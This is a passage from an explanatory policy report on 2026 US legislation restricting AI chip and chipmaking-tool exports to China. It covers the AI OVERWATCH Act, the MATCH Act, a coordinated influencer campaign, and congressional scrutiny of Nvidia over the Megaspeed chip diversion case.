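BIS could not change the thresholds for 24 months after the administration submitted its strategy. After that, changes would need a majority vote of an interagency committee, 30 days' consultation with Congress and a finding that they would not harm national security.

Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. To have any chance of loosening the thresholds himself, he would have to submit the strategy by January 20, 2027. Under the 18-month lock in Mast's original version, he would have had until July 2027.

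The bill combines two approaches Congress took in the 1990s. Its notice requirement resembles the 1997 law on supercomputers, and its ban on the strongest chips resembles the 1998 law on satellites. Khawam would prefer notice for all chips, because inertia can keep a ban in place after the reasons for it have gone. The satellite rules, which lasted until 2014, support that concern. But the supercomputer law shows the risk of leaving thresholds to the president, who can keep raising them. A temporary lock is a reasonable compromise, although 24 months is a long time in AI.

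### The arms-sales model

Mast based the notice requirement on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which requires the administration to notify Congress 30 days before approving a major arms sale, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 of these resolutions, and none has blocked a sale.

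A joint resolution goes to the president for signature like an ordinary bill. A president who wants the sale will veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override.

That record understates the law's effect, because most of the bargaining happens before Congress receives formal notice of a sale. The State Department usually tells the committees about a sale in confidence 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings and question who will use the weapons. If a senior member from either party objects, the department generally holds back the formal notice while they negotiate. A sale that Congress strongly opposes may therefore be changed or dropped without a vote.

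The practice depends on the administration's cooperation. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee member's objection, and Congress had no quick remedy. Khawam doubts that a similar practice would develop for chips, because the administration disagrees with the bill's purpose. BIS could simply send the formal notice and wait 30 days.

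Even then, members would learn from the notice who was buying the chips and how many, while they could still object. Few legislators want to defend selling chips to a company on the Pentagon's list, and opponents could ask them about it after each notice. Officials would also have to put their reasons in writing, which a later Congress could use against them if the chips ended up with China's military.

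In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced their own version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It has the same thresholds and waiting period but omits the clause about joint resolutions. Congress can pass a law to stop a sale even without that clause, so its omission is probably a smaller change than the loss of the fast-track procedures in Mast's December version. Those procedures would have made it harder for congressional leaders to avoid a vote, but neither the Senate bill nor the June text includes them.

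### Does the bill take the president's power?

Opponents said the bill would take away Trump's authority as commander in chief. It would limit what he can do, since he could no longer approve a Blackwell sale as part of a trade deal with Xi Jinping, but the objection is weak as a constitutional argument.

BIS can license chips only because Congress has delegated some of its power over foreign commerce, so Congress can set conditions on how BIS uses that power. Khawam adds that no court has struck down the arms-sales procedure on constitutional grounds. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the "legislative veto", in which Congress cancels an executive decision without sending the president a bill to sign. A joint resolution avoids that problem because it goes to the president.

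Congress has banned exports before. In 1998 it put commercial satellites under munitions rules, against the Clinton administration's policy. It also prohibits arms exports to governments that sponsor terrorism. A president can waive the arms ban if national security requires it, but the OVERWATCH Act has no waiver for restricted chips. Khawam thinks the lack of a waiver is defensible because it is hard to imagine an emergency in which the United States would need to send its best AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

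### Whose "America First"?

Mast's supporters presented the bill as nationalist from the start. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) calls the provisions protecting American supply "America First AI". It also quotes Oren Cass of American Compass saying of the bill, "This is how America First policy looks."

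FDD Action, which lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy, also supported the bill. Its endorsement, *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), calls America's lead in advanced chips critical to national security. In Mast's announcement, FDD Action's Connor Pfeiffer added the economic nationalists' argument, saying that chips must not help China's military "especially at the expense of American innovators."

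The bill's opponents used the same slogan to defend Trump's control. In mid-January, an X account called Wall Street Mav posted that the bill would undermine Trump's "America First strategy", and blamed "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staffers for it. Sacks reposted this with the comment "Correct."

The activist Laura Loomer, who has 1.8 million followers on X, called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight." She said it would take control away from Trump while he was "aggressively blocking" China's access to advanced chips. BIS had released its rule allowing H200 sales two days earlier.

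Loomer also warned that if Democrats won the House, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, "could greenlight sales of these chips to China." Democrats did win the House in November 2026. But the bill doesn't let Congress approve a sale that BIS has refused, and the House can't block a sale by itself.

Mast did not want to argue with Trump directly, so he treated the dispute as one between advisers. Newsmax quotes him as telling Sacks, "You can advise him to sell H200 chips to China if you want". Mast said he would advise the opposite. He also questioned his opponents' conservative credentials, calling Nvidia a "woke DEI company" in a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

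A former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite law made a more careful conservative argument against the bill in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He writes that the satellite law was well intentioned but gave foreign companies a reason to build satellites without American parts. He fears the chip bills would similarly drive customers to Chinese chips, and wants Republicans to instead support Trump's program for exporting American AI.

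As evidence, he notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But the Chinese government was also discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so American rules can't explain the whole increase. His account of the satellite industry has a similar weakness, because American manufacturers regained most of their lost market share while the law was still in force.

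Even so, his article identifies a real disagreement about what it means to put America first. Cass wants American companies to get scarce chips before Chinese ones, while the former congressman wants as much of the world as possible to depend on American technology. Loomer's argument was mostly about Trump's right to decide. Trump had already refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China, so the bill's ban on them would mostly have made his policy permanent. The main policy conflict was over the H200 and future chips like it.

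### The influencer campaign

The attacks on the bill began on January 15, after a month in which it had attracted little attention. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* collected posts from 12 conservative accounts, including Loomer, the activist Ryan Fournier and Brad Parscale, who once managed Trump's campaign. All the posts appeared within just over 27 hours. The accounts had about 9.2 million followers in total, though many people probably followed more than one.

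The posts had a lot of language in common:

| Shared feature | Number of accounts |
|---|---|
| Winning, losing or dominating the "AI race" | 8 |
| The bill would "strip" Trump of power | 7 |
| Trump's authority as "Commander in Chief" | 4 |
| Hakeem Jeffries by name | 3 |
| "Democrats and their Deep State partners" | 2 |
| "AI" misspelled with a lowercase L | 2 |

The first feature is weak evidence, because almost everyone in this debate talks about an AI race. The last two are much harder to explain as coincidence. People rarely type a lowercase L for the "I" in "AI" by accident, but they can easily copy one from someone else's text. At least some of the accounts were very probably working from shared material.

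That doesn't prove that anyone paid them. Model Republic found that six of the accounts had apparent ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a public relations firm that pays conservative influencers for posts. Two of the six had disclosed paid partnerships to promote one of the firm's projects, a film. Loomer has strongly denied taking money for her posts. Model Republic acknowledged that someone might have circulated talking points among political allies for free.

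A month later, in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston reported a similar burst of posts against a Florida bill on data centers, again within 27 hours. This time he concluded that the evidence pointed to a paid operation, probably run by Influenceable. A second burst makes it more likely that someone organized both, but it doesn't identify a client.

Mast blamed Nvidia, telling Huang on X that he and his "paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies. Nvidia had an obvious motive, and Huang had publicly opposed the bill earlier that month, saying that export control belonged with the Commerce Department and that "one source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty." But others, including AMD and some White House officials, also wanted the bill to fail. Nvidia did not respond to Model Republic or the Daily Caller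 News Foundation, and neither outlet found direct evidence that the company had paid for the posts.

The campaign doesn't seem to have worked. The Business Times' *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority over AI chip* reports that Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 the following week, with one member voting "present". Republican Michael McCaul said "Shame on them" of the people behind the posts. One unnamed source thought the campaign had made the bill more likely to pass. It may have, but the ban on Blackwell chips also helped. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the revised bill that included the ban, while the original had no Democratic sponsors.

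### From the committee to the defense bill

Banks introduced the Senate version on April 30 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In the House, Mast tried in June to add the bill to the defense bill but failed. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the version of the defense bill the House passed had no comparable provisions.

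The OVERWATCH Act had better prospects in the Senate. In mid-July, news broke that it would be in the manager's amendment to the Senate NDAA, a large package of changes agreed on by the bill's managers. The package would also include the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track chips abroad, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for the GAIN AI Act, supported all three bills.

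A news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) says the new version would shorten the ban on chips like the Blackwell from two years to 18 months. The ban has no end date in the earlier House and Senate texts, so the shorter period probably applies to the lock on the thresholds. If so, the change would give Trump a realistic chance to loosen the limits before leaving office. The administration had not taken a public position on any of the three bills.

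On July 14, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. As a result, the chip measures had no immediate route to a vote, even though they had support from both parties.

In August, American Compass and other conservative supporters wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, whose defense bill had no similar measures. They quoted Trump's AI Action Plan on denying computing power to adversaries and, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, described the Blackwell ban as a way to "codify existing restrictions". They also criticized legal chip sales to China without mentioning that Trump had approved them.

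Democrats were much less careful. When Xi visited Washington in September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump of negotiating away national security and demanded votes on the chip bills. A White House spokesperson replied that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Schumer's attack put pressure on Trump, but it also made the influencers' claim that the bill was a Democratic plot sound more plausible. Republicans had nevertheless agreed to keep the measures in the Senate package.

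Technology companies lobbied against all three bills, with the exception of Anthropic, according to Roll Call. It also reported that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google belonged to a trade group that led a campaign against the Chip Security Act. The companies were less united on the OVERWATCH Act. Model Republic listed Microsoft among the act's supporters in January, and the exemption for trusted cloud companies gave Microsoft a commercial reason to want it.

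In late September, Politico reported that Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to press Congress to remove the OVERWATCH provisions and change the Chip Security Act. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, the companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development and that parts of the legislation would be hard to carry out.

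They were using the approach that had defeated the GAIN AI Act, and they still had good access to the president. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had sat at Trump's table during the state dinner for Xi the week before. On the day of the report, Huang was due to attend a White House meeting on AI with Trump and Johnson. The chip measures would need their agreement to stay in the final bill. The White House later chose to revise the OVERWATCH Act, adding provisions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers, but by early November it still had not endorsed the bill, The Korea Times reports.

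## Chipmaking tools, allied firms and the MATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict the chips China can buy, but the restriction matters less if Chinese factories can make good substitutes. Those factories depend on machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The MATCH Act, another of the chip measures in the 2026 defense bill, would give the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to adopt American limits on selling and servicing these machines. If they refused, the United States would apply its own limits to their companies.

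### Machines, parts and repairs

The Dutch government has kept ASML's newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. The best of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, print through a thin film of water to get finer detail. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing the same layer several times.

SMIC uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives an industry estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%. At that rate, SMIC would need about twice as many wafers to produce the same number of usable chips.

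Chinese companies have therefore bought a lot of DUV machines. By one estimate, they have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would have little effect on those two companies until they had used up their stock.

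A ban on servicing would work faster. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same work for another employer.

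Parts would be harder to replace than people. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to supply one. Chinese companies can also make etching and deposition tools, which remove and add thin layers of material, at or near the standard that advanced chips require. They are much further behind in lithography.

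Tool controls can plausibly limit how many advanced chips China makes and how good they are. Brian Mast went too far when he said that without foreign tools "China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), since Chinese factories already own hundreds of these machines.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

Suppose that ASML wants to ship an NXT:2000i, an immersion machine, from the Netherlands to SMIC in Shanghai. The seller is Dutch, the buyer is Chinese and the machine never enters the United States. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the original version of the MATCH Act, lists several grounds on which American law could still apply:

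- ASML made the machine with American technology, software or equipment, which brings it under the foreign direct product rule.
- The machine contains controlled American parts, such as a laser from Cymer's factory in San Diego. BIS normally ignores American parts worth 25% or less of a foreign product going to China, but the bill would lower that limit to zero.
- The machine contains computer chips, which officials could presume that someone designed or made with American technology.

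Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that nearly every advanced chipmaking tool relies on some American technology. If ASML shipped the machine in violation of the rule, the United States could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American suppliers. ASML could not easily ignore that threat, because its California subsidiary makes lasers for its machines.

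The United States has mostly chosen not to use this power against its closest partners. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that key allies were exempt from American extraterritorial controls. He called for suspending the exemptions until those allies fully matched American restrictions, which is roughly what the MATCH Act would do.

### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

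After introducing its own controls in October 2022, the United States pressed Japan and the Netherlands to follow. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September the Netherlands began requiring licenses for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines, and a year later it added two older models. The Dutch government can therefore already refuse the sale in the example. The MATCH Act would take away much of its discretion and extend the restrictions to most other immersion machines.

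Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has fully copied the American controls on factories that make advanced chips. ChinaTalk reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't service equipment in those factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, including machines their governments would no longer let them sell. An older machine can therefore keep producing advanced chips for years after new sales stop.

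The Biden administration tightened US rules first and gave allies time to catch up. The Trump administration then made no substantial update to the controls on chipmaking tools, and the bill's sponsors decided to set a deadline themselves.

### What the companies earn in China

ASML's dependence on China has changed a great deal from year to year. The figures for 2022 and 2024 cover equipment sales only.

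| Company | Revenue from China | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | About 15% | 2022 |
| ASML | 40% | 2024 |
| ASML | 30–33% | 2025 |
| ASML | 19% | January–September 2026 |
| Applied Materials | A larger share than ASML | 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron | A larger share than ASML | 2026 |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | $19 billion in total | 2025 |

ASML's 2025 share was 33% according to IO+ and about 30% according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's other figures and the comparisons with Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron come from the Hindustan Times article.

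The three American companies earned their $19 billion even though direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%, according to Tom's Hardware. They probably supplied more from factories in other countries. The companies still sell to China, but American controls have excluded them from some of its most advanced factories, where their foreign competitors can still work.

American toolmakers want ASML and Tokyo Electron to face the same limits they do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised version of the bill from later in April, shows that lawmakers listened. It would let officials give allies extra time, but only if this didn't harm American companies' technology lead over allied competitors. That condition would serve the commercial interests of companies such as Lam Research, since it wouldn't matter to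 China's military whether American or allied toolmakers led.

ASML could lose more from the servicing provisions than the revenue it earns from servicing machines in China. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, IO+ reports. Servicing and upgrades worldwide brought in just over a quarter of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. If China accounts for a fifth of that business, as it does of ASML's sales overall, servicing and upgrades there bring in only 5–6% of total revenue. Dassen was presumably also counting new machines that Chinese factories wouldn't buy if ASML couldn't maintain them.

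### What the allied governments want

The Dutch government wants to protect ASML's sales, but its main public objection to the MATCH Act is that Washington would be making Dutch policy. It prefers to judge exports case by case and calls the bill's extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable". In June, Dutch ministers went to Washington to discuss the bill for the second time in a short period. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma left the talks mainly irritated.

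Sjoerdsma later told the Dutch parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. He said that if it passed, his government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the rest of the EU. Germany has its own commercial interest, because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers.

Sjoerdsma also objected that the United States was demanding tighter controls from its allies while letting China buy advanced AI chips. "That doesn't add up," he said. The criticism is fair to American policy as a whole, since the Trump administration had approved H200 sales, but less fair to the bill's sponsors, some of whom, including John Moolenaar, also want to restrict those chips.

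The Europeans expected Trump's more pragmatic approach to chip controls to protect them, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which summarizes Politico's reporting. When they complained to the White House, officials told them the bill was Congress's idea. Senator Pete Ricketts, its main Senate sponsor, refused to amend it to protect European industry.

The Korea Times reports that by November, administration officials had given Congress technical comments on the bill without endorsing it. That let the administration influence the bill's wording while avoiding blame for it abroad.

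China's Commerce Ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies if the bill became law. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore risk retaliation from China if they go along with the United States, and American controls on their companies if they don't.

### Eight months to agree

Under the revised House text, the process would run as follows, counting from the day the bill becomes law:

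1. American officials immediately start negotiating with every allied country that makes important chipmaking equipment.
2. Within 90 days, they review which machines and Chinese factories to restrict.
3. Within 120 days, they report to Congress on the talks, including any further incentives that allies might need.
4. Within 240 days, they either certify that all of these countries have matching controls or name those that don't. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.
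5. The Commerce Department then has to impose American controls on restricted equipment from each country named.

If the Netherlands later adopted matching controls, U.S. officials could lift the American ones and leave the Dutch government to issue the licenses. If U.S. officials then judged that the Netherlands had weakened its rules, including by approving licenses too freely, they would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days.

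Eastland reports that the final defense bill keeps this basic order, with negotiation followed by extraterritorial controls. Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months, which matches the revised House deadline. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the deadline would fall in August 2027.

The restrictions would cover advanced-chip factories in China, some factories belonging to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese toolmakers. Factories in China that foreign companies already owned would be exempt. Both House versions of the bill would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the controls as nearly permanent.

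### From a ban on repairs to a license

The bill's sponsors weakened it within weeks of introducing it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 36 votes to 8 on April 22, according to BillTrack50.

| | Original, April 2 | Revised, later in April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing restricted machines | License required, policy of denial | License required, no policy of denial |
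| Cryogenic etching tools | Countrywide ban | Ban removed |
| Immersion lithography machines | Countrywide ban | Countrywide ban |

Cryogenic etching tools cut patterns at very low temperatures. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make them, so removing the ban helped both an American company and its Japanese competitor. The servicing change mainly helped foreign companies, because American companies already couldn't service machines in China's advanced factories.

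Freifeld reports that the original bill upset companies in the United States and abroad, and that foreign companies considered the servicing provision controversial. A summary above the same story in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) attributes the changes as a whole to pressure from allies and American technology companies. ASML, Tokyo Electron and their governments had the clearest reasons to seek the servicing change, but neither account identifies who asked for it.

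Eastland presents the softer servicing rule in December as a change to the bill and a small win for toolmakers, but the House had dropped the policy of denial more than seven months earlier. Either the Senate version kept it longer or Eastland was comparing the final bill with the original.

The license might also help allied companies less than it appears to. If an ally missed the deadline, the revised House text would let its companies apply for licenses to service machines in restricted factories but would ban them from exporting almost anything to those factories. Read literally, the ban would cover spare parts, so an ASML engineer with a license could adjust SMIC's machine but might not be allowed to supply a new laser for it. The value of the concession would depend on how the final law and BIS treat parts, and on how many licenses BIS grants.

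### Will pressure drive out American technology?

Opponents argue that American pressure will lead foreign companies to remove American technology from their products. Satellite makers tried this under the 1998 munitions rules, with limited success, and ASML would probably find it harder. It could buy lasers from Gigaphoton instead of Cymer, but its machines would still contain chips made with American tools. Because the bill's limit on American content is zero, cutting the American share of a machine from 20% to 2% would make no legal difference. ASML would have to remove all of it, which seems unlikely within the five years the House versions would last.

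Chinese factories can replace American and allied tools more easily, at least in etching and deposition. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. The Internet Governance Project's figure is higher, but both show strong growth. Local suppliers gained this share while ASML and Tokyo Electron were still selling to China, so keeping allied tools available doesn't stop Chinese companies from developing their own.

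A stricter ban could still speed up Chinese toolmakers. A lithography veteran who writes under a pseudonym predicts that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography equipment. It could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them. The MATCH Act is meant to slow Chinese toolmakers by restricting their access to American and allied components, but ASML's Chinese engineers would keep the knowledge they already have.

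Supporters reply that uneven controls don't keep tools from China and only move sales from American companies to foreign ones. McGuire told Congress that gaps in Dutch and Japanese controls had shifted market share away from American firms. ASML's sales to China surged between 2022 and 2024, more likely because Chinese factories were stocking up before further restrictions than because ASML took sales from American companies, none of which makes competing lithography machines.

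The supporters have a better case in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies. If American rules stop Lam Research from selling a tool to SMIC and Tokyo Electron sells SMIC a similar one, Lam loses the order with little effect on SMIC. But extending the ban to Tokyo Electron wouldn't give Lam the order back, because SMIC would have to do without the tool or buy one from a Chinese company such as NAURA. American toolmakers would gain mainly because Tokyo Electron would have less money for research.

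Controls on all suppliers therefore make the most sense for lithography, where Chinese factories have no good substitute. Japan still has to take part, because Nikon also makes immersion machines and could take some of ASML's orders. The harm would extend well beyond AI, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which are common in cars and consumer electronics. China could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

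## The Nvidia investigation and the 2026 defense bill

When Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, the Senate's draft defense bill contained three chip measures and the House's bill contained none. A year earlier, negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act, which was also only in the Senate's bill. But by December 3, 2026, the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chair whose consent they needed had agreed to put all three measures into the final bill.

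During that month, Nvidia's chief executive resigned and returned, and congressional committees questioned him about how the company's chips had reached China.

### From the election to the hearings

On October 29, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The two are not related. She is a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them out. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* notes that the claim comes from officials speaking to the press, not from a court. China has denied that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang later testified that he had not suspected her.

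The main events that followed were:

- **November 3:** Democrats win at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They take control in January.
- **November 8:** Huang acknowledges the relationship, and Nvidia's board opens an investigation.
- **November 12:** Huang resigns.
- **November 16:** BIS releases its rule on rented computing.
- **November 17:** Nvidia's board says it does not intend to bring Huang back. The company says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.
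- **November 23:** The board reinstates Huang. BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List.
- **December 1 and 2:** Huang, and then Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, answer questions from two House committees in private.
- **December 3:** Huang testifies in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

The board changed its mind after Trump called in to its meeting. "And I convinced them," he told CNBC, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that senior officials also assured Nvidia that Huang's return as CEO posed no national security risk.

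Trump had an economic reason to step in, since Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after the resignation. Elizabeth Warren suggested other motives. She mentioned Nvidia's pledge of $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom and said that he apparently owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang testified that he was not aware of Trump's stake and did not believe that Trump expected anything in return for helping him. The pledge and the stock are good reasons to investigate, but neither proves that Trump and Nvidia made a deal.

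### Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records that NextShark cites. That is nearly twice what Nvidia earned from licensed data-center sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Megaspeed rented much of the equipment to Alibaba.

BIS had told companies that its rules did not cover rentals, so renting chips to Alibaba was not clearly illegal. The criminal investigation concerns possible export control violations, including whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Warren said that some of Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in data centers in Shanghai. If so, sending them there required a license, regardless of the rules on rentals.

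The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarized in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the following month.

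Huang gave the Senate a different reason for that decision. He testified that it followed a visit to a Megaspeed data center, where some employees did not want Nvidia's staff to examine their systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Both accounts could be true, since a request from federal investigators would be a good reason for Nvidia to send staff to the data center.

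The decision helps Nvidia's defense because the company cut off a large customer 17 months before the government restricted it. But it also shows that Nvidia had specific doubts about Megaspeed by mid-2025, so any later assurance that all of Megaspeed's chips were where they should be would have needed strong evidence.

Several allegations are still in dispute:

| Allegation | Who makes it | Reply |
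|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence | US officials, in press reports | China denies it |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | US authorities suspect it | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it |
| Nvidia sold chips to front companies as part of a deliberate strategy | Warren | Huang denies selling to customers that Nvidia believed were diverting chips |
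| The Commerce Department muzzled its investigators | Warren, citing press reports | The department says it followed proper procedure |

The last allegation comes partly from a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, but this is weak evidence of a cover-up because the department can bring criminal charges. The department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas, some of them months ago. A person familiar with the investigations told NPR that Nvidia was cooperating and that officials did not view it as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

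### A late blacklisting

BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List without waiting for a criminal case. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted the listing for months but that Commerce "had the pen." Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days.

Favoritism toward Nvidia could explain the delay, but so could a general reluctance to blacklist companies. BIS had not listed any company since October 2025, and the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that the government had also held off listing DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

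The listing creates a presumption that licenses for exports to Megaspeed will be denied. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, complained that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends an Entity List ban to many foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

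McGuire seems to be wrong about the best chips. A separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever a company makes them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. For those chips, the listing makes a license much harder to get than under the November rule, which provides for case-by-case review. McGuire's objection is more convincing for weaker chips, which the separate rule doesn't cover.

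The listing has little effect on chips Megaspeed already owns. Malaysia's government may have more effect on the chips located there, because it plans to tell the country's data centers not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, according to Bloomberg. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

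### What Huang conceded

At the Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Warren said Huang had previously insisted there was no evidence of this. Huang attributed the smuggling to companies several sales removed from Nvidia, "down the road from our customers' customers' customers."

Huang still denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. The denial covers only what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if a customer was smuggling chips on a large scale. Bessent had raised the harder question of whether Nvidia made a serious effort to find out who its customers were.

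Huang's answers on Megaspeed were hard to reconcile. CBS News reports that he did not believe the company had diverted chips to China, but acknowledged that it may have been smuggling them there in 2025. He also said he did not recall discussing Nvidia's sales ban with Alice Huang, although he said their relationship was continuing at the time. He did not believe he had given her sensitive information.

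The public knows less about the House sessions, because most information about them comes from lawmakers already critical of Nvidia. Brian Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" and said Nvidia probably had controls suited to a company that makes video game chips. Lawmakers also said Teter had contradicted Huang.

Huang's admission about smuggling mattered more to the defense bill than the inconsistencies did, because it strengthened the case for mandatory tracking. He told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that the government and industry had to work together.

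### Republican leaders and the incoming majority

In July, the House under Speaker Mike Johnson passed a defense bill without the chip measures. After Huang resigned, Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" in Congress on limiting chip exports to China and that he favored limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*. A Senate aide said that congressional Republicans were keen to put new restrictions into the defense bill.

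Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. He said in his opening statement that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Saying this on national television would have been awkward if he had blocked the bills in private.

Republicans also needed Democratic votes. Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines. In the Senate, Democrats had already shown in July that they could stop debate on the bill. Both parties wanted the chip measures in a bill that otherwise divided them.

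The election gave the Democrats more leverage. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker on January 3, said on November 9 that he would work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill. Warren will take over Scott's committee. Republicans who preferred moderate limits had a reason to settle in December, before Democrats could write their own. Democrats also had a reason to settle, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress.

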